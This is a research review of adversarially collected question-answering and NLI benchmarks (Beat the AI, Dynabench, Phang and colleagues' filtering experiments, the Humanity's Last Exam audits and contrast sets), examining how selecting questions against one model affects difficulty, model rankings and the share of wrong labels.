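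BiDAF learned almost nothing from the questions it had failed to answer. After training on the BiDAF set, it scored 11.6 F1 on that set's test questions and 20.9 on SQuAD, compared with 15.7 and 54.3 after training on the same number of SQuAD questions. Evidently, a network of that design could not learn to answer some of the questions from 10,000 examples. A retrained adversary's low score may therefore mean that the questions are hard to learn in general, or only that this model can't learn them.

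On ordinary questions, the effect of adversarial training depended on the adversary. RoBERTa lost 2.8 points on SQuAD when it trained on the BiDAF set and 10.7 when it trained on the RoBERTa set. On Natural Questions, whose questions come from real searches, the BiDAF set was better training data than SQuAD, by 4.1 points for RoBERTa and 1.6 for BERT. The RoBERTa set was slightly worse than SQuAD for RoBERTa and nearly six points worse for BERT. Bartolo and colleagues interpret this to mean that as the adversary gets stronger, the questions gradually become less like those that people write or search for in other settings.

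Adversarial training raised scores most on DROP, and the BiDAF set again helped more than the others. DROP was also built with BiDAF as the adversary. Comparison questions make up 11% of the sample from the BiDAF set, but only 1% and 3% of the samples from the BERT and RoBERTa sets, because BiDAF was poor at comparisons and such questions beat it easily. The choice of adversary affects a test's content as well as its difficulty.

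Training on both kinds of question removed the harm. When Bartolo and colleagues added the RoBERTa set to the full SQuAD training set of 87,599 questions, RoBERTa scored 86.5 on SQuAD, up from 86.3, and its score on the RoBERTa set rose from 26.7 to 45.9. It still failed to give the exact answer to more than half the questions in that set. BERT did slightly better than RoBERTa on that set after training on all the data, so such a test may not rank models reliably.

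### Writers with and without a model

These experiments vary the model but don't show how much it affects the questions people write. DROP and Quoref don't show this either, because neither has a comparison set that similar people wrote without an adversary. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) collected one in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to try to fool BERT, try to fool ELECTRA (a similar network from 2020), or write ordinary questions with no model.

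All three groups worked on the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers earned 75 cents for writing five questions on a passage. In the two adversarial groups, they earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, so fooling it with all five doubled their pay. A question again counted as fooling the model if the model's answer had an F1 below 40. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000, and 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions.

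The *Beat the AI* sets contain only questions that the model got wrong, but Kaushik and colleagues also kept the ones it got right. This let them separate the writer's attempt to fool the model from the selection of successful attempts, which other adversarial datasets combine.

They took every passage on which at least one question had fooled the adversary. If two of a passage's five questions had done so, they put those two in one set. They put two of the same five, chosen at random, in another set, and two of the standard group's five questions on that passage in a third. The three sets therefore cover the same passages with the same number of questions on each. The table shows F1 for models that had trained only on 23,100 examples from Natural Questions:

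| Adversary | Model tested | Questions that fooled the adversary | Random adversarial attempts | Standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT | 17.1 | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| ELECTRA | ELECTRA | 10.8 | 57.8 | 60.9 |
| ELECTRA | BERT | 31.9 | 72.6 | 78.5 |
| ELECTRA | RoBERTa | 64.4 | 75.8 | 79.8 |

BERT scored 3.9 points lower on questions written by people trying to fool it than on standard questions. Keeping only the questions that fooled it lowered its score by another 28.1 points. Selection thus accounts for 88% of BERT's total drop of 32 points, and for 94% of ELECTRA's drop.

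The effect of the writers' intent is probably smaller than 3.9 points. Each passage is in the study because at least one adversarial question on it fooled BERT, and the random sample may include that question. No such condition applied to the standard questions.

Selecting the questions that fooled ELECTRA lowered ELECTRA's own score by 47 points, BERT's by 41 and RoBERTa's by 11. ELECTRA's drop therefore overstates how much harder the questions were for RoBERTa, whose score fell less than a quarter as much. The absolute scores in the table are harder to trust than the differences within a row. BERT scored 49.1 on one set of standard questions and 78.5 on the other, although the same group wrote both. The two sets cover partly different passages, but that difference seems too small to explain a 29-point gap.

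A writer's intent may still matter. The BERT model trained on Google queries scored 80.5 on them, but it did so badly on crowdworkers' ordinary questions that workers could often earn the bonus without trying anything special. In *Beat the AI*, BERT scored 90.3 on ordinary SQuAD questions, so workers had more reason to change how they wrote. They also got more practice, because they had to keep trying until they beat the model.

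The workers in Kaushik and colleagues' study asked different kinds of questions when trying to fool BERT. In development sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial attempts and 50 of the successful ones. Workers seem to have noticed that BERT was good at dates and asked about other things instead. In samples of 100 questions from each set, 7 standard questions needed numerical reasoning, compared with 18 of the random attempts and 11 of the successful ones. A few workers wrote stranger questions, such as one asking for the number in the passage that is one digit less than the largest. The instructions had ruled out questions about the passage's own structure, and the validators removed most of them.

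### Training on the three kinds of question

Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on each kind of question and tested them on 12 other datasets, including SQuAD, DROP, HotpotQA, NewsQA and Natural Questions. BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 after training on standard questions than after training on adversarial ones, and on 6 of them the gain was more than 10 points of exact match. RoBERTa's average F1 over the 12 datasets, calculated from their results for BERT's question sets, shows the same order:

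| RoBERTa trained on | New questions alone | New questions plus the original 23,100 |
|---|---|---|
| No new questions | – | 59.1 |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 51.0 | 55.8 |
| Random adversarial attempts | 55.6 | 60.3 |
| Standard questions | 57.5 | 61.4 |

Adding the successful adversarial questions to the original training data made RoBERTa worse on average, while adding randomly chosen attempts made it slightly better. The attempts that failed to fool BERT were therefore useful for training, and a protocol that discards them loses some of the ordinary questions a model needs to learn from.

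DROP was an exception. RoBERTa scored 51.2 F1 on it after training on the random adversarial attempts and 38.9 after training on standard questions. Adversarial training also helped on the sets from *Beat the AI*. On the RoBERTa set, RoBERTa scored 32.2 after training on questions that had fooled BERT and 23.4 after training on standard ones. Training against one adversary prepares a model for tests that other people built in the same way. But it also lowered scores on most of the other datasets, which matters if the aim is better reading in general.

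Bartolo and colleagues' results look more favourable to adversarial data than Kaushik and colleagues' do, but much of the difference comes from the choice of adversary. Bartolo and colleagues got their best results on ordinary questions from the BiDAF set. Kaushik and colleagues used only BERT and ELECTRA, and their findings are closer to what Bartolo and colleagues saw with stronger adversaries. The studies differ most on mixed data. Adding adversarial questions to SQuAD did not lower RoBERTa's score on SQuAD, whereas adding them to Natural Questions lowered its average score on datasets it had not trained on. It seems to be easier for a model to maintain its score on a familiar kind of question than to improve on unfamiliar ones.

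### Dynabench's case for repeated rounds

If a test goes out of date when a better model arrives, its designers can put that model in the loop and collect new questions. In 2020, Facebook's AI researchers released Dynabench, an open online platform based on this idea. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) justify the platform by arguing that models now match people on new static benchmarks within a few years but still fail on simple examples. Each round starts with the best current models. People look for examples that the models get wrong, other people check those examples, and researchers use them both as a test and as training data for the next round's models.

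The validated model error rate then provides a new measure of progress. It is the number of model errors that human checkers confirm, divided by the number of examples people entered, and it should fall as models improve. The rate was between 33% and 44% on each of the platform's first four tasks.

For question answering, the first round consisted of the three sets from *Beat the AI*, which supplied 36,000 examples. The second round's adversary was a RoBERTa trained on SQuAD and the first round's questions. Kiela and colleagues report 36,406 examples across both rounds, which suggests that the second had only just begun.

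The error rate depends on the question writers as much as on the model. In a 2022 contest on Dynabench, each team wrote 100 extractive questions on short passages, and the team with the highest validated error rate won (*longhorns at DADC 2022*, 2022). A falling rate could therefore mean that the model has improved, or that the current writers are less skilled or persistent than earlier ones.

In response to objections to their plan, Kiela and colleagues accept that adversarial questions may be unnatural, and recommend combining them with ordinary ones in both training and testing. They also accept that a test may depend too much on its adversary, and propose using ensembles of adversaries with different designs. They report that an example for Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, but think the extra money could be worthwhile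 if the test stays useful for longer.

Another objection is that progress might be cyclical. Writers concentrate on the current model's weakness, the next model fixes it but regains an older one, and later writers have to find that one again. To prevent this, proponents suggest testing each model on all earlier rounds as well as the newest. They expect that writers will then find and remove every bias "in the limit", meaning after enough rounds.

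### Can the rounds stall?

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) examines that expectation mathematically, under assumptions that favour it. In each round, researchers train a model whose error rate on the current data is at most ε. Writers then find all the examples that the model gets wrong, with no bias towards any particular kind. The researchers mix those examples with the original data and all earlier failures, then repeat the process. After the last round, they combine the models' predictions by vote.

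If training were perfect and ε were zero, three rounds would be enough for a majority vote of the models to always be right. No model would repeat an earlier model's mistake, so at most one of the three could be wrong about any example.

With imperfect training, three rounds still help a lot. A short calculation shows why, if the original data represent the questions of interest and every part of the mix has equal weight:

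1. The first model is wrong on at most a share ε of all examples.
2. Half of the second model's data are the first model's failures. Its overall error is at most ε, so it can be wrong on at most 2ε of those failures. Both models are then wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all examples. By the same reasoning, the second model is wrong on at most 2ε of the original data.
3. The third model's data have three equal parts, so it can be wrong on at most 3ε of each. It shares at most ε × 3ε = 3ε² with the first model's errors and 2ε × 3ε = 6ε² with the second's.
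4. The vote fails only when at least two models are wrong, which happens on at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε² of the examples.

If ε is 1%, the vote is wrong on at most 0.11% of examples, compared with up to 1% for a single model.

Shirali and colleagues prove that further rounds can't guarantee an error below the order of ε². This is because a model can forget earlier rounds. Each round adds another part to the mix, so every part becomes a smaller share of the whole. With 100 equal parts and ε at 1%, a model could get every example from one earlier round wrong and still meet its target. Changing the weights of the parts doesn't remove the limit. A more elaborate design that runs several sequences of rounds and combines their results reaches an error of the order of ε³, but it would be much more work to organise.

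Label errors make matters worse because a good model will disagree with a wrong label in every round, so the process keeps collecting that example. Shirali and colleagues show that the data then concentrate on mislabelled examples and represent the task less and less. ReCoRD's filter had the same weakness after a single pass, keeping many flawed questions.

These worst-case results show that many rounds may fail to help, but not that progress must stall in every real project. Shirali and colleagues found that it did stall in simulations on two common datasets.

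### Twenty rounds in practice

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds with real writers. In each round, workers read a paragraph and wrote a sentence that either followed from it or didn't, and the model had to judge which, rather than answer a question. To make so many rounds affordable, they used only ten paragraphs, taken from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday.

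The researchers compared three conditions, with different workers in each. In the first, workers had no model. In the second, they tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed. In the third, the researchers retrained RoBERTa after every round on all the data collected so far. Each condition produced 550 sentences a round, and other workers checked every label. Either at least three people had to agree unanimously or four out of five had to agree, so this study had fewer label errors than the theory's pessimistic case.

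For the final test, three of the researchers and five other specialists wrote 1,000 sentences about the same ten paragraphs without using a model. They meant the sentences to be hard without exploiting any particular model's faults.

After the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences was ahead. Its progress then slowed, and by round 20 the order had reversed. The model trained on sentences from the updated-adversary condition reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. The model trained on sentences from the fixed-adversary condition scored between the two. People scored 93.2%. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because validation scores were levelling off.

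This may help to explain why Kaushik and colleagues found so little benefit. They collected only one round of data, and ordinary data also did better here when there were only a few rounds. Writers facing an updated model also had to keep finding new ideas. They fooled it less and less often, while the rate for the fixed model stayed roughly constant, and their sentences grew longer and more complex. Their data also had fewer artefacts than the ordinary data. A model that saw only the writers' sentences, without the paragraphs, guessed 69.7% of the labels correctly, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary data. The figure for the fixed adversary was 69.3%, so updating the model added variety but did not remove more of this artefact.

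Part of the gain was specific to RoBERTa. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same three collections, it scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data from the fixed adversary and 85.8% with data from the updated one. Updating the adversary thus gave ALBERT a 2.7-point advantage over ordinary collection, about half of RoBERTa's. Each adversarial sentence also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

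The gain did not extend to other texts. On HANS and part of MNLI, models from all three conditions did about as well as the RoBERTa they started from. Twenty rounds, with roughly 700 training sentences on each of ten paragraphs, had improved the model on those paragraphs but not on the task in general. A project with thousands of paragraphs might do better, and Wallace and colleagues call for such experiments, including on question answering. It would cost far more, though, because the model improved quickly only when the writers covered each paragraph so thoroughly.

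### What became of the platform

In May 2021, Facebook added a service to Dynabench for testing uploaded models, as Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* (2021) announced. Facebook later handed the platform to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for testing computer hardware. By then, Dynabench had more than 1,800 registered users, who had contributed over 500,000 examples. The original code page, Facebook Research's *dynabench*, now directs visitors to the MLCommons version.

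MLCommons afterwards merged Dynabench with DataPerf, a set of contests about the quality of training data, into one working group. Max Bartolo, who led *Beat the AI*, is one of its three chairs. The group's page, *Data-centric ML*, still describes collecting data with people and models in the loop as the group's central question. The goals for Dynabench include three new tasks a year and better support for experiments with large language models. The group as a whole also aims to find a "sustainable funding model".

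## Can a test built from one model's failures compare models fairly?

Kiela and colleagues defended Dynabench by pointing out that models soon match people on fixed benchmarks. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that this is a problem but argue that Dynabench's remedy, collecting examples on which current models fail, is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

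It isn't sufficient because a question can defeat a model for bad reasons, such as ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer. It isn't necessary because a test of ordinary questions can still separate good models from better ones. For that, the questions must cover the whole task, have reliable labels and be numerous enough to detect small differences. (Bowman and Dahl add that a benchmark should not reward models for social prejudice.)

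They also see two ways adversarial selection can damage a comparison. First, it can remove questions that test skills the adversary already has. Workers who wrote against BERT, for instance, learned to avoid questions about dates because BERT was good at them. A later model that was bad at dates would lose few points on the resulting test, even though dates matter to anyone reading a history article.

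Selecting questions that one model, the adversary, gets wrong can also favor a model that is different but no better. A new model can beat the adversary's score by making fewer mistakes or by making different ones, because the test leaves out the questions that would reveal them. Bowman and Dahl imagine a team that trains its model only on text the adversary never saw, so that the two models make fewer of the same errors.

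### Four models and one adversary

Suppose that designers have 1,000 questions with correct labels, and that model A, the adversary, answers 800 of them. They keep the 200 that A got wrong and test three other models on them:

| Model | Right, of all 1,000 | Right, of the 800 A answered | Right, of the 200 A missed | Score on the filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the adversary | 800 | 800 | 0 | 0% |
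| B, a different design | 800 | 700 | 100 | 50% |
| C, a close relative of A | 800 | 760 | 40 | 20% |
| D, weaker but very different | 750 | 630 | 120 | 60% |

A, B and C are equally accurate on the full set, but their filtered scores range from 0 to 50%. D is the least accurate of the four on the full set but scores highest on the filtered set. D got 170 questions wrong that A answered correctly, and the filter removed all of those questions.

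A model's score on such a test is

1 − (errors it shares with the adversary) / (all the adversary's errors).

The formula doesn't include the errors a model makes elsewhere. Leaving A out of the ranking therefore wouldn't make it fair, because C's resemblance to A would still lower C's score. If B had been the adversary, B would have scored 0% and A 50%.

Real models may not differ this much. If A's failures were the hardest questions for every model, the filtered test would lower every model's score without changing their ranking. Experiments are needed to show how far this is true.

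### Phang and colleagues' 18 adversaries

Phang, Bowman and colleagues ran the largest such experiment. They used 18 pre-trained models, ranging from a tiny network trained on very little text to a large DeBERTa, which was then one of the best language models for these tasks. They filtered each dataset with each model in turn as the adversary, then tested all 18 models on every filtered version. The four datasets were MNLI and SNLI, which contain sentence pairs; Cosmos QA, a multiple-choice reading-comprehension test on personal stories; and SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations.

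They filtered with AFLite, which drops items whose labels simple classifiers can predict from a model's internal representation. Because they were studying tests rather than training data, they changed the procedure slightly. They trained the classifiers only on training questions, and in each round they dropped every test question that the classifiers predicted reliably. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test questions.

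The tested models were fine-tuned separately, on the full unfiltered training sets. An adversary and its counterpart among the tested models therefore shared their pre-training but not their fine-tuning, much as A and C might in the example.

| Dataset | Accuracy before filtering | After filtering with the strongest adversaries | Order of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 60–91%, mostly 80–90% | 35–45% | Greatly distorted |
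| SNLI | 73–93% | 35–45% | Greatly distorted |
| Cosmos QA | 42–88% | Mostly far above chance | Stronger models tend to lead, but the order varies |
| SocialIQA | 42–81% | Mostly far above chance | Stronger models tend to lead, but the order varies |

Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests for all models. When the best DeBERTa model filtered MNLI, no model scored above 45%, while guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. Much of the added difficulty therefore affected models other than the adversary, which supports the designers of adversarial tests.

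But the order of the models changed from one adversary to the next, even when Phang and colleagues excluded each adversary's own result. The reading-comprehension test was less affected than the sentence-pair tests. Phang and colleagues suggest that Cosmos QA and SocialIQA were still hard for these models, so the simple classifiers had fewer easy questions to find.

Phang and colleagues offer two explanations for the unstable rankings. The filtered tests may be unreliable because of what each adversary removes, or the remaining questions may be so hard that most models are close to guessing and luck decides the order. A rough calculation shows that luck could change the rankings considerably. If 1,000 questions remain and two models each have a true accuracy of 40%, their scores can differ by 4 points by chance. When eighteen models are spread over 10 points, neighbors in the ranking are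 on average only 0.6 points apart.

Chance is a poorer explanation for the adversaries' changes in rank. When a test was filtered with the same pre-trained model that was being ranked, nearly every model placed several positions lower than on the full test, and none placed higher. The weakest models had no room to fall. If chance alone had moved the models, those in the middle of the table should have risen about as often as they fell.

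The weakest models also did slightly better on three of the datasets when the adversary was stronger. This may be because weak models share crude rules, such as judging two sentences by the words they have in common. Filtering with a weak adversary keeps questions where those rules fail, which other weak models also tend to get wrong. A strong adversary answers those questions correctly, so the filter removes them.

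#### Questions written against a model

There is less evidence on model-in-the-loop writing, because people have to write a new dataset for each adversary. Phang and colleagues could use only Adversarial NLI, whose adversaries were BERT and RoBERTa, and the AdversarialQA sets from *Beat the AI*. They trained their models on ordinary data and tested them on both.

In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, annotators wrote questions to fool RoBERTa. Most models scored at chance on these questions, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa scored well below chance. If the questions had only been too hard, it would have scored at chance like most other models, so its lower score suggests that it was penalized for being the target.

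On AdversarialQA, question sets written against stronger adversaries were harder for all models, though stronger models still tended to score higher. The adversaries again showed signs of being at a disadvantage, but Phang and colleagues do not draw strong conclusions because only two of their 18 models served as adversaries. None of the 18 was a GPT-style text generator, so the size of these effects may differ for current systems.

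A short 2022 version of the study adds a third method, in which a program alters existing examples until a model fails. Phang and colleagues again report that the tests are harder and the rankings unstable, and they advise researchers to "tread carefully".

### How filtering concentrates wrong labels

In the four-model example, every label was correct. Real datasets contain wrong labels, and a filter tends to keep them. Their share of the filtered test depends on how good the adversary is.

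Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions are mislabelled. An adversary that is 90% accurate on the other 950 misses 95 of them. The filter keeps those 95 and the 50 mislabelled questions, so 34% of the 145 surviving questions are mislabelled. An adversary with 98% accuracy misses only 19, so 72% of the 69 surviving questions are mislabelled, and a flawless reader would score 28% on the resulting test.

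In general, if *w* is the original share of wrong labels and *a* the adversary's accuracy on the rest, the share of wrong labels after filtering is

*w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*)).

As *a* approaches 1, this share approaches 100%. A better adversary removes more good questions, but it doesn't remove the bad ones.

The calculation assumes that the adversary never agrees with a wrong label, that wrong labels are no more common on hard questions than on easy ones, and that nobody checks the surviving questions. The first assumption is a little too strict. If the 98% adversary matched 10 of the 50 wrong labels, the other 40 would survive and make up 68% of the test. The second assumption probably makes the calculation understate the share of wrong labels, because people also mislabel hard questions more often.

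Phang and colleagues' results on annotator agreement fit this account. Five people had labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and at least three had to agree. Average agreement on the items that survived filtering was lower when the adversary was stronger, while agreement on the items removed in the first round was high for every adversary. Low agreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong, though, and Phang and colleagues can't tell how many of the surviving items were mislabelled, ambiguous or difficult enough for careless people to get wrong.

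Ambiguous items can also make comparisons between models less fair. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most American speakers would say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued for yes. A model can learn from the training data which reading annotators usually prefer, and score higher than a person who gives an honest opinion. On a test full of such items, the ranking depends partly on how well each model predicts the annotators' habits. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for these items and scoring models on how well they predict the whole spread of opinion. This could let filtered tests make use of disagreement, which plain accuracy scoring can't do.

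A study of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, suggests that filtering against a very strong adversary may leave mostly questions with wrong answer keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 (91%) had a wrong answer key, though those 63 were only about 1% of all the questions tested.

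### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Auditors have studied Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions filtered against several leading models, more closely than any reading test built this way. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers and organisers then chose the 2,500 in the public set.

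If just 5% of the 70,000 attempts came with a wrong answer, and all of those stumped the models, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%. Human reviewers would have to find these errors, but *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did not require them to spend more than five minutes checking a question's solution.

In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used human review and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. It judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, and released a smaller set of checked questions.

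Phan and colleagues responded by estimating that experts disagree with 15.4% of the recorded answers across the whole test and 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% in those subjects when they relied on a single reviewer. These figures are lower than FutureHouse's, partly because several reviewers can persuade one another that an answer one of them flagged is correct. Even so, 15.4% is large for a test on which leading models are often only a few points apart. Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they would keep updating.

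A second audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts checked each question, models attempted it eight times, and another group of experts made the decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The share of sound questions could be higher than the 27% approved unchanged, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which isn't scored, and many of the uncertain questions were in subjects that the experts couldn't settle.

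Zhai and colleagues then tested seven models on the text-only questions before and after correction. In this table, "changed" questions are those where they revised the problem or the answer:

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed, original | Changed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
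| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For most of the models, the gain on the whole test is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. This implies roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a faulty problem or answer, which is closer to FutureHouse's estimate than to Phan and colleagues'.

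The faults lowered every score by 8 to 12 points but didn't change the order of the models, apart from breaking one tie. Claude Opus 4.5's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 5.1 points to 2.4, and on the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Wrong labels can therefore distort models' scores and the gaps between them while still ranking the models much as a cleaner test would.

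The corrected questions were also relatively easy. GPT-5.2 answered 52.5% of them correctly, compared with about 40% of the other questions, if the corrected ones are 26% of the total. For Grok, the figures are 43% and 24%. This would be expected if the filter had kept many of these questions only because their original answers were wrong. But the unchanged group still contains uncertain questions, and some may have wrong answers that lower its scores. Models also suggested some of the corrections, which could have made the corrected answers more like the ones models tend to give.

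Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points on the whole test, about the same as its competitors, so these results show no sign that the corrections favoured it.

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the test and o1 8.0%, while GPT-5, released after the test, reached 25.3%. The *Nature* version describes the low scores as "partially by design", because the collection process tried to exclude questions that existing models could answer. It attributes the few correct answers to chance, since a model may guess right on one attempt and wrong on another, and warns against reading small changes near zero as progress. Some of GPT-5's lead over the older models therefore comes from the organisers choosing the questions before it was available. Its makers could also have seen the public set.

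### What defenders can say

Adversarial selection avoids wasting effort on easy questions. If two models both answer a question correctly, that question doesn't help determine which is better. Bowman and Dahl accept this. They estimate that a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many, even though both improvements remove 5% of the remaining errors.

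That factor may be too high. For two independent scores near *p* that differ by *d*, the number of questions needed is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*². This ratio is 0.16/0.01² = 1,600 in the first case and 0.0196/0.001² = 19,600 in the second, so the second needs about 12 times as many questions. Still, Bowman and Dahl calculate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions.

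However, a question that every model gets wrong is as useless for comparing them as one that every model gets right. Before filtering, 16 of Phang and colleagues' 18 models scored within 10 points of each other on MNLI, and after filtering with the strongest adversary, all 18 did. The filtered test had fewer questions and no wider spread of scores, so it was probably worse at telling models apart. Phang and colleagues didn't measure statistical power directly, and a milder filter might have improved it.

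Using several adversaries, as Bartolo and colleagues proposed, might also spread the penalty more evenly. Phang and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. Humanity's Last Exam used several adversaries and accepted a short-answer question only if all of them got it wrong, but it had no single-adversary version for comparison. Even if the method works, it puts all the adversaries at a disadvantage against new models.

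Adding a second adversary would also increase the share of wrong labels. If a question must defeat two adversaries that are each 90% accurate and make unrelated errors, only 9.5 of the 950 good questions survive on average, alongside the 50 bad ones. The share of wrong labels rises from 34% with one adversary to 84% with two. Real models make many of the same errors, so the true figure would lie between these.

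Human validation can catch wrong labels, and it has the best evidence behind it. ReCoRD's crowdworkers rejected half of the questions that had passed its filter, and Zhai and colleagues' corrections raised every model's score. But the checking must be very thorough when the adversary is strong. If validators found 40 of the 50 wrong labels in the earlier example and kept every good question, the 98% adversary would still leave a 29-question test with 10 wrong labels. Validation also can't restore the questions the adversary answered, so it doesn't reduce the bias against the adversary or return the missing skills to the test.

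Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, propose reporting accuracy separately for each level of difficulty. They measure a question's difficulty by how often a population of models gets it wrong. Suppose a model answers 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly. It scores 72.5% on an adversarial test that is half hard. If only 20% of ordinary questions are hard, reweighting the two results gives an estimated ordinary accuracy of 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86%.

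The method works if the hard questions in the test are a fair sample of the hard questions in the original data. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested it on sets of small images, where they could meet that condition by drawing extra hard items from the same source. Questions that people write to fool a model don't meet the condition, and neither do questions chosen because one model failed them. In the four-model example, the 200 remaining questions include none of the equally hard ones that A happened to answer correctly, so no reweighting could show that D is the weakest.

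Bowman and Dahl would reserve adversarial methods for occasional competitions and keep an ordinary benchmark for everyday use. In a competition, people would write a separate set of valid questions to try to defeat each system, and the system that was hardest to defeat would win. A fair result would require equally skilled writers to spend equal effort on each system, and they would have to start again whenever a new one entered.

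## How can one check that a harder test still measures reading?

The competitions that Bowman and Dahl propose could rank systems, but they wouldn't show why a question is hard. It may need careful reading, be ambiguous, have a wrong reference answer, or contain a clue that the adversary missed. Researchers have devised checks for each of these possibilities. Dataset designers can run the simplest before publication, while others need answers from dozens of models or a record of how the passages have changed over the years.

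### Leaving out the question or the passage

The easiest check is a partial-input baseline, a model given only the passage or only the question. If it scores nearly as high as a model given both, models can do well on the dataset without finding answers in a text. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran this check on five popular datasets, because papers introducing such datasets often didn't report it. They kept each model's design and corrupted its data. For the passage-only version, they gave each passage a random question but kept the original answer. For the question-only version, they randomised the passage. If the model had to pick its answer from the passage, they scattered the possible answers among random words.

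| Dataset | Both inputs | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing prepositions | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a word missing from the 21st. When the word was a preposition, the model did slightly better without the story. In Who-did-What, a model chooses, usually from three or four names, the person missing from a news sentence. The model got over half right without seeing that sentence.

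Models given only the question or only the passage scored so low on SQuAD that Kaushik and Lipton called it "unusually carefully-designed". Yet a year earlier, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe had shown how far a model could get on SQuAD by choosing a span of the right type near the question's words. A model needs both the question and the passage to find, for example, the date nearest to the question's words, so removing either one disables this shortcut along with genuine reading. A low partial-input score therefore rules out only clues that are entirely in the question or entirely in the passage.

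Low scores can also come from the output format, as with the DROP baselines that couldn't return a calculated number, or from a baseline model too weak to find the clue, as with SWAG's four small networks. High scores are now ambiguous too, because a current language model that answers without the passage may have used an artefact or may already know the fact.

Kaushik and Lipton also recommend testing how much of the passage a model needs. When filling in missing names in the Children's Book Test, one model scored 22.6% with all 20 sentences of the passage and 22.8% with only the last. Such a test can expose a shortcut that needs both the question and the passage, as the single-sentence model did on Quoref.

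### Changing the answer with a small edit

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed changing the input instead of removing it. Experts, usually a dataset's own designers, edit a test question or its passage as little as possible so that the right answer changes. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. The many researchers who took part included Dua and Dasigi, who led the work on DROP and Quoref respectively.

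DROP's question about King Charles, who sailed to Castile in 1517 and travelled to Barcelona in 1518, can illustrate the method. An expert could make two edited versions:

| Version | Edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original: where did Charles go first? | None | Castile |
| Edited question | "First" becomes "second" | Barcelona |
| Edited passage | 1517 becomes 1519 | Barcelona |

A model that answers with whichever place the passage mentions first gets the original right and both edited versions wrong. A model that compares the dates but ignores the word "second" fails only on the edited question. The original question alone can't distinguish either model from a careful reader.

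Gardner and colleagues therefore report consistency as well as the average score. Consistency is the percentage of contrast sets in which a model answers every version correctly, including the original. They tested MTMSN, a BERT-based model that can also calculate, on DROP and XLNet on Quoref:

| Dataset | Original F1 | F1 on edited versions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
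| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% |

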